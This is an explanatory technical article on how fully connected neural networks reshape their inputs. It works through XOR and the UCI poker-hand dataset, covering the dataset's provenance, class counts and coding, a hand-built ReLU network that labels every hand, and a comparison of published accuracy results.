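# Small tabular datasets such as UCI poker-hand as tests of how neural networks transform their inputs

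## What does it mean to say that a neural network transforms its inputs?

A neural network is a function made of many small, similar calculations, with numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Anyone can read the settings after training, but a list of thousands of numbers explains very little. Researchers who want to know how a network reaches its answers therefore often start with a task small enough to check completely, such as one based on a small tabular dataset. A tabular dataset is a table in which each row describes one case and each column holds one attribute. For a classification task, another column holds the label, the class that the network should predict. The main example is the poker-hand dataset from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets for machine learning. Each row describes five cards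 with ten numbers, and the label names the hand.

### From a row of numbers to a point in space

A fully connected network passes each row through a series of layers, and every neuron in a layer receives all the numbers that the previous layer produced. The neuron multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, called the bias, to get its preactivation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), its preactivation is 0.87. A nonlinear function then turns the preactivation into the neuron's output, called its activation. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which leaves 0.87 unchanged. If the bias were −0.5, the preactivation would be −0.13 and the ReLU would replace it with 0.

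For a whole layer at once, the calculation is

x(l) = ReLU(W x(l−1) + b)

where x(l) is the list of activations in layer l and x(0) is the original row. The weight matrix W has one row of weights for each neuron, b lists the biases, and every layer has its own W and b. The expression inside the outer brackets is an affine map, meaning multiplication by a matrix followed by adding a bias. An affine map can stretch, rotate, shear, shift or flatten a set of points, but it sends straight lines to straight lines (or, if it flattens them completely, to single points). The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

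A list of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a list of a hundred numbers is a point in a hundred-dimensional space. A table of a thousand rows is therefore a cloud of a thousand points. A neural network transforms its inputs in the literal sense that each layer moves these points to new places, sometimes in a space with more or fewer dimensions. A point's new position is the list of activations that the layer produces for that input, which is called the layer's representation of the input. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it as an alternative, learned version of the original observation. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* shows this process for a network trained on two spirals that wind around each other in a plane. The layers gradually deform the spirals until a straight line can run between them.

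### Why the classes must come apart

That final straight line is a requirement of the architecture. The output layer of a classifier normally computes one score per class, each a weighted sum of the last hidden activations h plus a bias, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Write the scores of classes i and j as uᵢ·h + cᵢ and uⱼ·h + cⱼ. The two tie where

(uᵢ − uⱼ)·h + (cᵢ − cⱼ) = 0

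which is the equation of a line if h has two numbers, of a plane if it has three, and of a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in any higher dimension. Nothing after the last hidden layer can bend this boundary. If the network labels every row correctly, then flat boundaries divide the classes in the last hidden representation, a property called linear separability.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that the usual training objective directly pushes only the last layer to become linearly separable, and that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

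Affine maps cannot bring separability about. Suppose that a flat boundary v·y + c = 0 divides the classes after an affine map y = Wx + b. Substituting for y gives (Wᵀv)·x + (v·b + c) = 0, which is a flat boundary in the original space that divides the same classes in the same way. So the classes were separable already. Stacking affine maps does not help either, because two in a row amount to one:

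W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

A deep network without nonlinear functions is therefore equivalent to a one-layer network. All the gain in separability must come from the ReLU. The ReLU has no adjustable parameters, so training can only change where the points lie when the ReLU acts on them. *Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) compares the affine map to positioning metal on an anvil and the ReLU to the hammer blow.

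### XOR, worked through

The smallest standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute it. The neuron would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b that make w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b positive for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and zero or negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the expressions for the first pair of inputs shows that w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be positive, but adding those for the second pair shows that the same sum must be zero or negative, so no such weights and bias exist.

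One hidden layer with two neurons is enough. Jurafsky and Martin work through a network, which they take from an earlier textbook, with these hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR label | Preactivations | Hidden point (h₁, h₂) | Output h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
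| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The classes are now linearly separable, because the line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ in the hidden plane separates (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (2, 1).

The preactivation column shows that the affine map alone does not make the classes linearly separable. It merges the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) into one point, and Jurafsky and Martin credit this merger with making the separation easy. But the three resulting points, (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), lie on a straight line with the class-1 point in the middle, so no flat boundary can separate it from the other two. The ReLU then changes only one number in the table, the −1 in the top row, to 0. This bends the line at (1, 0), so a straight boundary can now separate the middle point from the others. Keup and Helias call this kind of bend a fold.

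Extra neurons can also help by adding dimensions to the input. *Learning Internal Representations* describes an XOR network with one hidden neuron, in which the output neuron receives the hidden activation h alongside the two original inputs, x₁ and x₂. If h is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the four rows become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The third coordinate lifts one corner of the square out of its original plane, so the plane x₁ + x₂ − 2h = ½ can separate the rows whose XOR is 1 from those whose XOR is 0.

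Some shapes need the added dimension to become linearly separable. One example is two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, with one class on each ring. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that a feedforward network with monotonic activation functions, such as ReLU, cannot make the rings linearly separable if its layers are only three neurons wide, however many layers it has. The proof relies on the linking number, an integer that counts how often one closed curve winds through another. The linking number is zero for any two curves that a plane can separate, and layers of that width either preserve it or make the rings intersect. The theorem is about continuous closed shapes, so it does not directly limit what a narrow network can do with a table, whose finitely many rows are separate points with no linking number.

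### Two instruments for looking at hidden layers

With two hidden neurons, a sheet of graph paper shows everything. With a hundred, researchers need summaries, and two of them come up constantly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The number of directions with variance above zero, or above some small threshold, is the dimensionality of the representation. In the XOR network the preactivations lie on a line, so PCA counts one direction; after the ReLU it counts two. An affine map can never raise this count, so a rise between a layer's preactivations and its activations must come from the nonlinear function. Keup and Helias use PCA in this way. PCA counts a bent line as two-dimensional, even though a single number is enough to locate a point on it. Keup and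 Helias also warn that a plot of the leading components is useful only if the directions of large variance are also the ones that matter to the task.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio use probes to measure how linearly separable the classes are at each depth. The best possible probe on the raw XOR inputs gets three of the four rows right, and on the hidden layer it gets all four. In ResNet-50, a large image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell almost without interruption, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. Later layers make the information they retain easier for a linear classifier to use, but no layer can add information about the input. The XOR layer discards some, since its hidden points no longer show which of the two inputs was 1.

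A good probe score is easy to overinterpret, because even random layers can produce one. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe error drop from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Rauber and colleagues also found that an untrained network kept images of the same digit close together. A probe score therefore needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network. The probe may also memorise the labels if a layer has too many neurons for the number of examples. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes stresses that a probe shows only what a researcher can extract from a layer, and that finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention, such as altering the activations and watching the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further methodological limits in research on language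 models.

### Few columns, a finite list of inputs, and a known rule

A dataset like poker-hand can seem simple because it has few columns, because a computer can list its possible inputs, and because an exact written procedure gives the label. These properties are easy to confuse, but a dataset can have any one of them without the others, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

Inputs with few columns are easy to picture. *Visualizing Representations* observes that with low-dimensional networks, such as those trained on the spirals in the plane, "we can just look at their representations". Hidden layers are harder to picture because they are usually wider than the input; Keup and Helias learned little from three-dimensional PCA plots of networks trained on the ten columns of poker-hand. A small number of columns still provides a useful baseline. Ten columns can vary in at most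 ten directions, so if a hidden layer varies in forty, the network's nonlinear functions have created at least thirty of them.

A task is enumerable if a computer can list and test all its possible inputs. This depends on both the number of columns and the number of values each column can take. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow 1,048,576 different rows, which an ordinary computer can run through a small network quickly. A hundred such columns allow about 10³⁰ rows, too many for any computer to list. Two columns of exact physical measurements allow infinitely many, so the spirals are low-dimensional but not enumerable. With an enumerable task, a researcher can count a network's errors instead of estimating its accuracy, and can plot a neuron's preactivations for every possible input.

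Even when all of a task's possible inputs can be listed, a dataset is exhaustive only if it contains every one of them. Keup and Helias trained on what they describe as the exhaustive poker data because they thought the network would then learn the true structure of the task, making it easier to interpret. However, training on every input leaves no unseen inputs for testing whether the network can generalise.

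Having a known rule is different from having a complete table of inputs. A one-line rule determines whether a string of a hundred binary digits contains an odd number of ones, but there are far too many such strings to list. A clinic could record one doctor's decision for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no symptoms and have a complete table, yet nobody might be able to write a rule for those decisions other than looking them up. With a known rule, researchers can correctly label new inputs and find errors in the existing labels. The rule also suggests what to look for inside the network. Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a cat in a photograph, but a pair in poker is defined by two cards of equal rank, so a researcher can train a probe to detect equal ranks in each hidden layer.

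Even together, all three properties do not determine how a network solves the task. XOR has two columns, four possible inputs and a one-sentence rule, but a second network solves it differently, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and output h₁ + h₂. Both networks give the correct answer on all four rows, so on those inputs only their hidden layers differ. The earlier network in effect counts the ones and merges (0, 1) with (1, 0), while the second takes the difference between the inputs and merges (0, 0) with (1, 1). At the point (½, ½), which is not in the table, the earlier network returns 1 and the second returns 0.

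## What does the UCI poker-hand dataset contain, and is it exhaustive?

The UCI poker-hand file contains a small sample of the task's possible inputs. It has 1,025,010 rows, whereas there are 311,875,200 ways to deal five cards in order from a 52-card deck, which is few enough to enumerate. Keup and Helias call their poker data exhaustive, but the UCI file is not.

### Where the dataset came from

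Robert Cattral and Franz Oppacher, of Carleton University in Ottawa, used the data in research on programs that discover rules. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Poker Hand* (2006) page dates the donation to 31 December 2006, but its recommended citation gives 2002, the year Cattral and Oppacher published a paper with D. Deugo on evolving rules from data. According to the documentation by Cattral and Oppacher (2007), reproduced in *Poker Game Dataset*, the 2002 paper used a slightly different version with more classes that was considerably more difficult. They presented *Discovering rules in the poker hand dataset* (2007) at a conference on genetic and evolutionary computation.

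In the documentation, Cattral and Oppacher report that the dataset was challenging for classification algorithms and that "relational learners" had an advantage on some classes. A relational learner can use conditions that compare columns, such as "these two cards have the same rank". Most rule learners can only use conditions on single columns, such as "card 1 is a king". Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2022) explain in *On the Incremental Construction of Deep Rule Theories* that these single-column learners need a separate rule for each combination of rank and pair of card positions. With 13 ranks and 10 ways to choose two positions out of five, they need 130 rules just to detect that two cards match.

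Researchers had used poker hands for this purpose before. *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning from Interpretations* describes a program that generated random hands to test relational learners. The hands were sorted into six classes, from "nothing" to "four of a kind", which left out straights and flushes. Four of a kind was so rare that a learner needed a large dataset to see enough examples, and the UCI file has the same problem.

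### What a row looks like

Each row lists the suit and rank of card 1, then those of card 2, and so on, followed by the label. The suit codes are 1 for hearts, 2 for spades, 3 for diamonds and 4 for clubs. The rank codes are 1 for an ace, 2 to 10 for the number cards, 11 for a jack, 12 for a queen and 13 for a king. Cambronero, in *Poker Hand Dataset*, gives this example:

1, 1, 1, 10, 1, 11, 1, 12, 1, 13, 9

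The first two numbers represent the ace of hearts, and the next four pairs represent the ten, jack, queen and king of hearts. The final 9 is the label for a royal flush. Most hands rank much lower. An example from McGill University has the nine and queen of spades, the nine of clubs, and the four and king of diamonds. In the UCI format it would be 2, 9, 2, 12, 4, 9, 3, 4, 3, 13, 1, where the final 1 means one pair.

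Cattral and Oppacher split the rows into 25,010 for training and 1,000,000 for testing. Other researchers have changed this split. *An Empirical Evaluation of Four Algorithms for Multi-Class Classification* (2010) includes a version called Poker525k, which adds the first part of the original test set to the training set. It also includes several smaller versions. Two published results on "poker-hand" may therefore come from training sets that differ twentyfold in size.

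The copies in circulation also differ slightly. OpenML, another public repository, has a copy called *poker-hand* (2015) with 1,025,009 rows, one fewer than the UCI files. The missing row has the label 0, since that class has 513,701 rows on OpenML and 513,702 in the UCI files. Perhaps a conversion program read the first row as column headings. Another OpenML version, also credited to Cattral and Oppacher, omits the royal flushes and so has nine classes.

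### Counting the hands

The first card can be any of 52, the next any of the remaining 51, and so on, which gives

52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48 = 311,875,200

ordered hands. Any five cards can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so there are 2,598,960 hands if order does not matter. The UCI format keeps the order, which is why the UCI Machine Learning Repository counts 480 possible royal flushes instead of the usual four.

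The column ranges allow 52⁵ = 380,204,032 rows, but about 18% of these contain the same card twice and so could not be dealt from a single deck. A list of all possible inputs must either exclude these rows or include a rule for labelling them.

Each class has a count that follows from a few choices. For one pair, there are 13 possible ranks for the pair and 6 ways to choose its two suits. The other three cards need three different ranks from the remaining 12, which gives 220 choices, and each can have any of four suits:

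13 × 6 × 220 × 4³ = 1,098,240

*Counting Rocks! An Introduction to Combinatorics* (2021) counts the hands in the rarest classes in the same way. A run of five ranks can start at any of ten ranks, from ace to ten, and can be in any of four suits, which gives 40 hands. The four that start at ten are royal flushes, and the other 36 are straight flushes. These counts assume that each hand belongs only to its best class, so a full house is not also counted as three of a kind. UT Austin's *Combinatorics and Probabilities for Poker Hands* states this convention explicitly.

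| Label | Hand | Number of hands, ignoring order | Share of all hands | Training rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 1,302,540 | 50.118% | 12,493 | 501,209 |
| 1 | One pair | 1,098,240 | 42.257% | 10,599 | 422,498 |
| 2 | Two pairs | 123,552 | 4.754% | 1,206 | 47,622 |
| 3 | Three of a kind | 54,912 | 2.113% | 513 | 21,121 |
| 4 | Straight | 10,200 | 0.392% | 93 | 3,885 |
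| 5 | Flush | 5,108 | 0.197% | 54 | 1,996 |
| 6 | Full house | 3,744 | 0.144% | 36 | 1,424 |
| 7 | Four of a kind | 624 | 0.024% | 6 | 230 |
| 8 | Straight flush | 36 | 0.0014% | 5 | 12 |
| 9 | Royal flush | 4 | 0.00015% | 5 | 3 |
| | Total | 2,598,960 | 100% | 25,010 | 1,000,000 |

The number of ordered hands in each class is 120 times the number in the third column. The test counts come from Cambronero, who also copies the training percentages from the dataset's documentation. The training counts are those percentages multiplied by 25,010.

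### The extra straight flushes and royal flushes

Cambronero writes that the class distribution follows that of the real game. In the training set, this is true of the eight most common classes but not of straight flushes and royal flushes. A random draw of 25,010 hands would contain, on average, 0.35 straight flushes and 0.04 royal flushes. The training set has five of each, about 14 and 130 times the expected numbers. The probability of drawing five or more royal flushes by chance is below one in a billion.

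The other eight classes add up to exactly 25,000 rows. This suggests that Cattral and Oppacher drew 25,000 hands at random, found no straight flushes or royal flushes among them, and added five of each. The test set shows no sign of a similar addition. It has 12 straight flushes and three royal flushes, compared with averages of 13.9 and 1.5 for a random draw.

Even with the additions, the training set contains at most five of the 480 ordered royal flushes. The test set contains only three, so misclassifying one lowers a network's success rate on that class by 33 percentage points.

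### How much of the domain the file covers

If no row appears twice, the file contains 1,025,010 of the 311,875,200 ordered hands, or 0.33%. Any repeated rows would make the share smaller.

The share is much larger if order does not matter, because a hand then counts as present when any of its 120 orders is in the file. If n rows are random draws from N equally likely hands, the share of hands that appear at least once is about

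1 − e^(−n/N)

With n = 1,025,010 and N = 2,598,960, this is 32.6%, or about 847,000 hands. Ten extra rows make the real file not quite a uniform sample, but they hardly affect the result. Roughly two thirds of all five-card hands therefore do not appear in the file in any order.

The same formula gives the expected overlap between the training and test sets. The 25,010 training rows would cover just under 1% of unordered hands, so around 9,600 of the million test rows should have the same five cards as some training row. Only about 80 of these should also list the cards in the same order. This overlap is too small to affect an accuracy score much.

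### Changes that leave the label alone

Reordering the cards never changes the name of a hand. Relabelling the suits, for example by swapping hearts and spades, doesn't change it either, because a flush only requires all five cards to share a suit. There are 120 card orders and 24 ways to relabel four suits, so a single row can have up to 120 × 24 = 2,880 versions with the same label. Some hands have fewer, such as a royal flush, which has only 480 because rearranging the three suits it does not contain has no effect.

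Ranks can be relabelled less freely. Any relabelling would preserve pairs, full houses and the other classes based on equal ranks, but most would break up the straights. One exception keeps the ace fixed and reverses the other ranks, so that 2 swaps with the king, 3 with the queen, and so on up to 7 with 8. This turns every straight into another straight. It changes the labels of only eight hands, the four royal flushes and the four straight flushes from ace to five, which trade places, so the labels otherwise don't distinguish high cards from low ones.

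These symmetries affect how much of the file is new to a network. If hands that differ only in card order and suit names count as one type, the 2,598,960 hands reduce to 134,459 types. Of these, 83,655 contain 24 hands each, 48,503 contain 12, and 2,301 contain four. A uniform sample as large as the whole file would miss a type of k hands with probability e^(−0.394k), which is less than one in 10,000 for k = 24 and about one in five for k = 4. It would miss about 900 types in all, less than 1% of the total.

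So the file contains a very small fraction of the possible ordered hands but almost every type of hand. The training set alone would cover about 17% of the types, and about 18% of the test rows would belong to a type in the training set. An ordinary fully connected network doesn't benefit from this at the start of training. Each column has its own weights, so two orders of the same hand are different inputs, and the network has to learn from examples that they are equivalent.

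### What the integer codes impose

The codes put the suits in an order that poker does not have. Changing a card from hearts (1) to clubs (4) therefore moves a neuron's preactivation three times as far as changing it from hearts to spades (2). A neuron that gives two suit columns equal weight cannot distinguish a heart and a diamond (1 + 3) from two spades (2 + 2). The dataset's distributors disagree on what the codes mean. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the suits as ordinal, meaning their order matters. SCI2S's *Poker Hand data set* describes all ten columns as nominal, meaning the numbers are only names, but declares them as integers.

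Rank codes have a meaningful order, except at the ace. An ace is next to a king in a royal flush, but their codes, 1 and 13, are as far apart as possible. UCI defines a straight as five cards "sequentially ranked with no gaps", so it is unclear whether ten, jack, queen, king and ace of mixed suits would count. The number of straights in the test set shows that they do. If the ace could be used at only one end, there would be nine possible runs, and a million random hands would contain about 3,530 straights on average. With the ace at both ends, there are ten runs and the average is about 3,925. The test set has 3,885, which is close to the second figure and about six standard deviations from the first.

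One-hot coding, a common way to remove the false order, replaces each code with a row of zeros and a single 1 that marks the value. Each card then needs 4 + 13 = 17 columns, so a hand needs 85. The inputs can vary in only 75 directions, because each card's four suit columns always add up to 1, as do its 13 rank columns. The original format has ten directions, so a researcher who measures how many directions a hidden layer adds has to state which coding the network received.

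Cambronero goes further and replaces the ten columns with 17 counts, one for each rank and suit. The royal flush of hearts becomes a 1 in each of the columns for ace, ten, jack, queen and king, a 5 in the column for hearts, and zeros elsewhere. All 120 orders of a hand produce the same row, and the counts still determine the label. No affine map of the original integer codes can produce these counts, although Cambronero calls the recoding a linear transformation. An affine map would keep the rank codes 1, 2 and 3 on a straight line, but the count columns turn them into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which do not lie on one. The recoding therefore performs part of the nonlinear transformation that the network would otherwise have to perform, which makes the recoded data less suitable for studying how a network transforms its inputs.

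### Generating every hand

A researcher who wants exhaustive data can generate it without the UCI file, using a short program that lists every choice of five cards from 52 and labels each one by rule. The main step, as in the McGill University code, is to count the cards of each rank. Counts of 4 and 1 mean four of a kind, 3 and 2 a full house, 3, 1 and 1 three of a kind, 2, 2 and 1 two pairs, and 2, 1, 1 and 1 one pair. If all five ranks are different, the program checks for a flush and a straight.

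The McGill code tests for a run by checking whether the highest rank minus the lowest is 4. With the UCI codes, that test would miss every run from ten to ace, because the ace is 1 and the king is 13, a difference of 12. The program therefore needs to check separately for the ranks 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Comparing the total for each class with the table above will reveal this mistake. Once the program is correct, it can also check every label in the UCI file.

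At one byte per number, the 2,598,960 unordered hands and their labels take up about 29 megabytes. The ordered hands take up about 3.4 gigabytes, but a program can generate them in batches without storing them all. The choice between these two lists also changes the task. A program that lists each hand once will usually write its cards in a fixed order. If the cards are sorted by rank, cards of equal rank are always adjacent, and a network can find a pair by comparing the four neighbouring pairs of cards instead of all ten pairs. A network trained on every hand in sorted order may still fail when the same cards arrive in another order.

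Smaller decks have the same order problem but far fewer possible deals. Beck and colleagues generated every ordered deal of two cards from a six-card deck, three from an eight-card deck and four from a twelve-card deck, and labelled each by whether it contained a pair. The resulting datasets have 30, 336 and 11,880 rows.

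## What must a network compute to name a poker hand, and do networks learn it?

Most poker hands get their names from cards that share a rank. A network that receives the ten integer codes must therefore find equal numbers in different columns, which no affine map can do. If d is the rank of one card minus the rank of another, their ranks match when d = 0. Zero lies between the negative and positive differences, so, as with XOR, no single flat boundary can separate it from the rest.

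A small ReLU network can nevertheless name every hand correctly, and its weights can be worked out manually. The construction below shows which intermediate quantities are enough, and makes it possible to calculate what a network would score if it computed only some of them. A trained network may well find a different solution.

### Equal ranks

Three hidden neurons can detect whether two cards match:

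m(d) = ReLU(d + 1) − 2 ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 1)

| d | ReLU(d + 1) | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − 1) | m(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For any positive whole number d, the sum is (d + 1) − 2d + (d − 1) = 0, and for any negative whole number all three activations are 0. So m(d) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The same three neurons work for all 13 ranks.

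Five cards form ten pairs, so 30 hidden neurons can test them all. Let s be the sum of the ten results. Three equal cards contain three matching pairs and four equal cards contain six, which gives:

| Ranks in the hand | s |
|---|---|
| All different | 0 |
| One pair | 1 |
| Two pairs | 2 |
| Three of a kind | 3 |
| Full house | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Four of a kind | 6 |

The output layer can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of s peaks at a middle value such as 2. It doesn't have to, because the network predicts the label with the highest score. Give the label whose value in the table is k the score

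2ks − k²

This equals s² − (s − k)². Since s² is the same for every label, the label whose k is closest to s scores highest. A hand with ranks 9, 12, 9, 4 and 13 has one match, so s = 1. The scores for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 are 0, 1, 0, −3, −8 and −24, so "one pair" scores highest. The six groups of hands are therefore linearly separable in the representation these 30 neurons produce.

### Flushes and straights

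The same unit, m, also works for suits. Applying it to the suit codes of all ten pairs gives a total of 10 for a flush and at most 6 for any other hand. Four comparisons are enough, though, because all five suits are equal if each card has the same suit as the next one. Absolute differences need even fewer neurons. Since |e| = ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e), eight neurons can add up the absolute suit differences between the four pairs of neighbouring cards. This sum, Q, is 0 for a flush and at least 1 for any other hand.

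Straights depend on how far apart the ranks are. Let D be the sum of the absolute rank differences over all ten pairs. In five consecutive ranks, four pairs differ by 1, three by 2, two by 3 and one by 4, so

D = 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20

Five different ranks give a value of 20 if they are consecutive and at least 24 otherwise. Repeated ranks can also give 20, as in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, so the network must check that s = 0.

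Computing D takes one more neuron. For each pair, |d| = 2 ReLU(d) − d, and the network already computes ReLU(d). If r₁ to r₅ are the ranks, the ten differences add up to 4r₁ + 2r₂ − 2r₄ − 4r₅. This sum is never below −72, so if the extra neuron adds 72 to it, the result is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

The ace-high straight fails this test because the code for an ace is 1. The ranks 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 give D = 52, but so do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13, which are worth nothing in mixed suits, so no function of D can distinguish the two hands. Coding the ace as 14 would fix the ace-high straight but cause the same problem for the straight from ace to five.

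The network therefore needs extra neurons that respond to high cards and aces. For a card of rank r, ReLU(r − 9) is 1 for a ten, 2 for a jack, 3 for a queen, 4 for a king and 0 for anything else, while ReLU(2 − r) is 1 only for an ace. Let P be the sum of these two activations over all five cards. When no rank repeats, P reaches its maximum of 11 only for ten, jack, queen, king and ace.

A second hidden layer can combine the results with four neurons. One passes s on unchanged, and the others are:

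a = ReLU(21 − D − 7s)

b = ReLU(P − 10 − 4s)

f = ReLU(1 − Q)

Each of these three is either 0 or 1. An ace-high straight makes b equal to 1, any other straight makes a equal to 1, and a flush makes f equal to 1. The terms in s keep a and b at 0 when ranks repeat. The output layer keeps the six scores above and adds four more:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight | 2(a + b) − 1 |
| Flush | 2f − 1 |
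| Straight flush | 3(a + f) − 4 |
| Royal flush | 3(b + f) − 4 |

For a royal flush, b and f are 1 and a is 0, so the straight and the flush each score 1, the straight flush scores −1 and the royal flush scores 2. The network has 30 + 1 + 10 + 8 = 49 neurons in its first hidden layer and four in its second, and it labels all 311,875,200 ordered hands correctly.

### What a partial solution would score

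Accuracy can be misleading, as removing parts of this network shows. With only its 30 rank-matching neurons and their output layer, the network would still name 99.41% of all hands correctly, even though those neurons receive no information about suits and do not detect straights. This is because straights and flushes of every kind make up only 0.59% of hands.

Macro F1 is more sensitive to such gaps. For one class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's hands that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is close to 1 only if both are. Macro F1 is the plain average over the ten classes, so royal flushes count as much as "nothing". The class counts for the full deck give these scores:

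| What the classifier does | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "nothing" | 50.12% | 0.07 |
| Recognises "nothing" and one pair, and calls all other hands one pair | 92.37% | 0.19 |
| Recognises all rank matches, but no straights or flushes | 99.41% | 0.60 |
| Applies the whole rule, but never places an ace above a king | 99.96% | 0.89 |
| Applies the whole rule | 100% | 1.00 |

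Macro F1 has the opposite weakness on the UCI test set, where a fifth of the score depends on 12 straight flushes and three royal flushes out of a million hands. If a network that had missed all three royal flushes found one of them, with no false positives, its F1 for that class would rise from 0 to 0.5 and its macro F1 by 0.05. Recall for each class, reported with the number of hands in that class, is more informative than either summary.

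### Published scores for trained networks

Published accuracies for ordinary fully connected networks range from 50% to 99.7%. The lowest comes from *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Morillo and Hospedales, 2018), which compared three kinds of classifier on 14 datasets. Its ordinary network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and scored 50.0% on poker-hand, about the same as always answering "nothing". An ordinary decision tree, which sorts rows by a series of thresholds on single columns, scored 65.1%. The paper's proposed method, a decision tree built from neural network parts, also scored 50.0%.

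*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) made the 50% figure for ordinary networks better known. TabNet is a neural network for tables that works in several steps, using an attention mechanism to choose a few columns at each step. On poker-hand it scored 99.2%, against 50.0% for an ordinary network and 71.1% for XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees. LightGBM and CatBoost, two similar programs, scored 70.0% and 66.6%. Arık and Pfister also swap the two tree results from Yang and colleagues, listing 50.0% for the ordinary tree and 65.1% for the neural one.

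Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *InterpreTabNet*, found almost no gap between TabNet and an ordinary network. Averaged over 20 runs, TabNet scored 99.00% and the ordinary network 99.70%. InterpreTabNet, a variant of TabNet designed to make its choice of columns easier to read, scored 99.50%. TabTransformer, which applies the attention-based architecture of language models to table columns, did best with 99.81%. XGBoost was still far behind at 75.57%.

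The small differences among the leading models are not reliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, Si and colleagues give 99.13% for InterpreTabNet and 99.23% for TabNet, which reverses their order. The reported standard deviations are also doubtful. For a mushroom dataset, the paper lists an average accuracy of 100.00% over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. No run can exceed 100%, so an average that rounds to 100.00% allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.02 points. These discrepancies could not explain the difference between 50% and 99.7%.

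Two student papers report results in between. Cambronero's first network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, got 59% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.12. It correctly labelled 77% of the "nothing" hands, 48% of the pairs and almost none of the rest. After searching over settings, Cambronero reached over 95% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 0.80 with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, although this network misclassified every royal flush. Bhat, Selvam and Dali, in *NN-based Poker Hand Classification and Game Playing*, added rare hands to the training file, bringing it to about 70,000 rows. Their network, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, labelled 94.8% of its test hands correctly.

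| Source | Hidden layers of the ordinary network | Rows for training | Input columns | Choice of settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50, 50 | Not stated | Not stated | Same for all 14 datasets | 50.0% |
| Arık and Pfister | 50, 50 | Probably 25,010 | Suits and ranks | Taken from Yang and colleagues | 50.0% |
| Cambronero, first attempt | 10, 10 | 25,010 | 10 scaled codes | Rules of thumb | 59% |
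| Cambronero, after search | 100, 100, 100 | 25,010 | 10 scaled codes | Grid search | Over 95% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 50 | Up to about 70,000 | 85 | Not stated | 94.8% |
| Si and colleagues | Up to 80, up to 30 | About 820,000 | 10 codes | Grid search | 99.70% |

TabNet's 99.2% is slightly lower than what the 30 rank-matching neurons alone would score, so it doesn't show that TabNet recognised any straights or flushes. The ordinary network tested by Si and colleagues averaged 99.70%. A network that missed every straight could score at most 99.61%, so theirs must have recognised some straights in at least some runs.

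Cambronero's best network has a lower accuracy than TabNet, but its macro F1 of 0.80 gives better evidence about the rare hands. The six classes that depend on equal ranks (counting "nothing") can contribute at most 0.60 to that average, and royal flushes contributed nothing. The network's average F1 on straights, flushes and straight flushes must therefore have been at least 0.67.

### Why the scores disagree

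Arık and Pfister give two explanations for the failure of ordinary networks, and neither fits the other results. They blame the imbalance between the classes, but Si and colleagues' ordinary network scored 99.70% on data that were just as imbalanced. They also say that ordinary networks "cannot learn the required sorting and ranking operations", but the hand-built network doesn't sort the cards, since it compares each pair directly.

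A lack of neurons is not a good explanation either. The hand-built network has 49 neurons in its first hidden layer and four in its second, so it would fit inside a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50. If Yang and colleagues' network used ReLUs, it had enough neurons for a perfect solution, but training did not find one.

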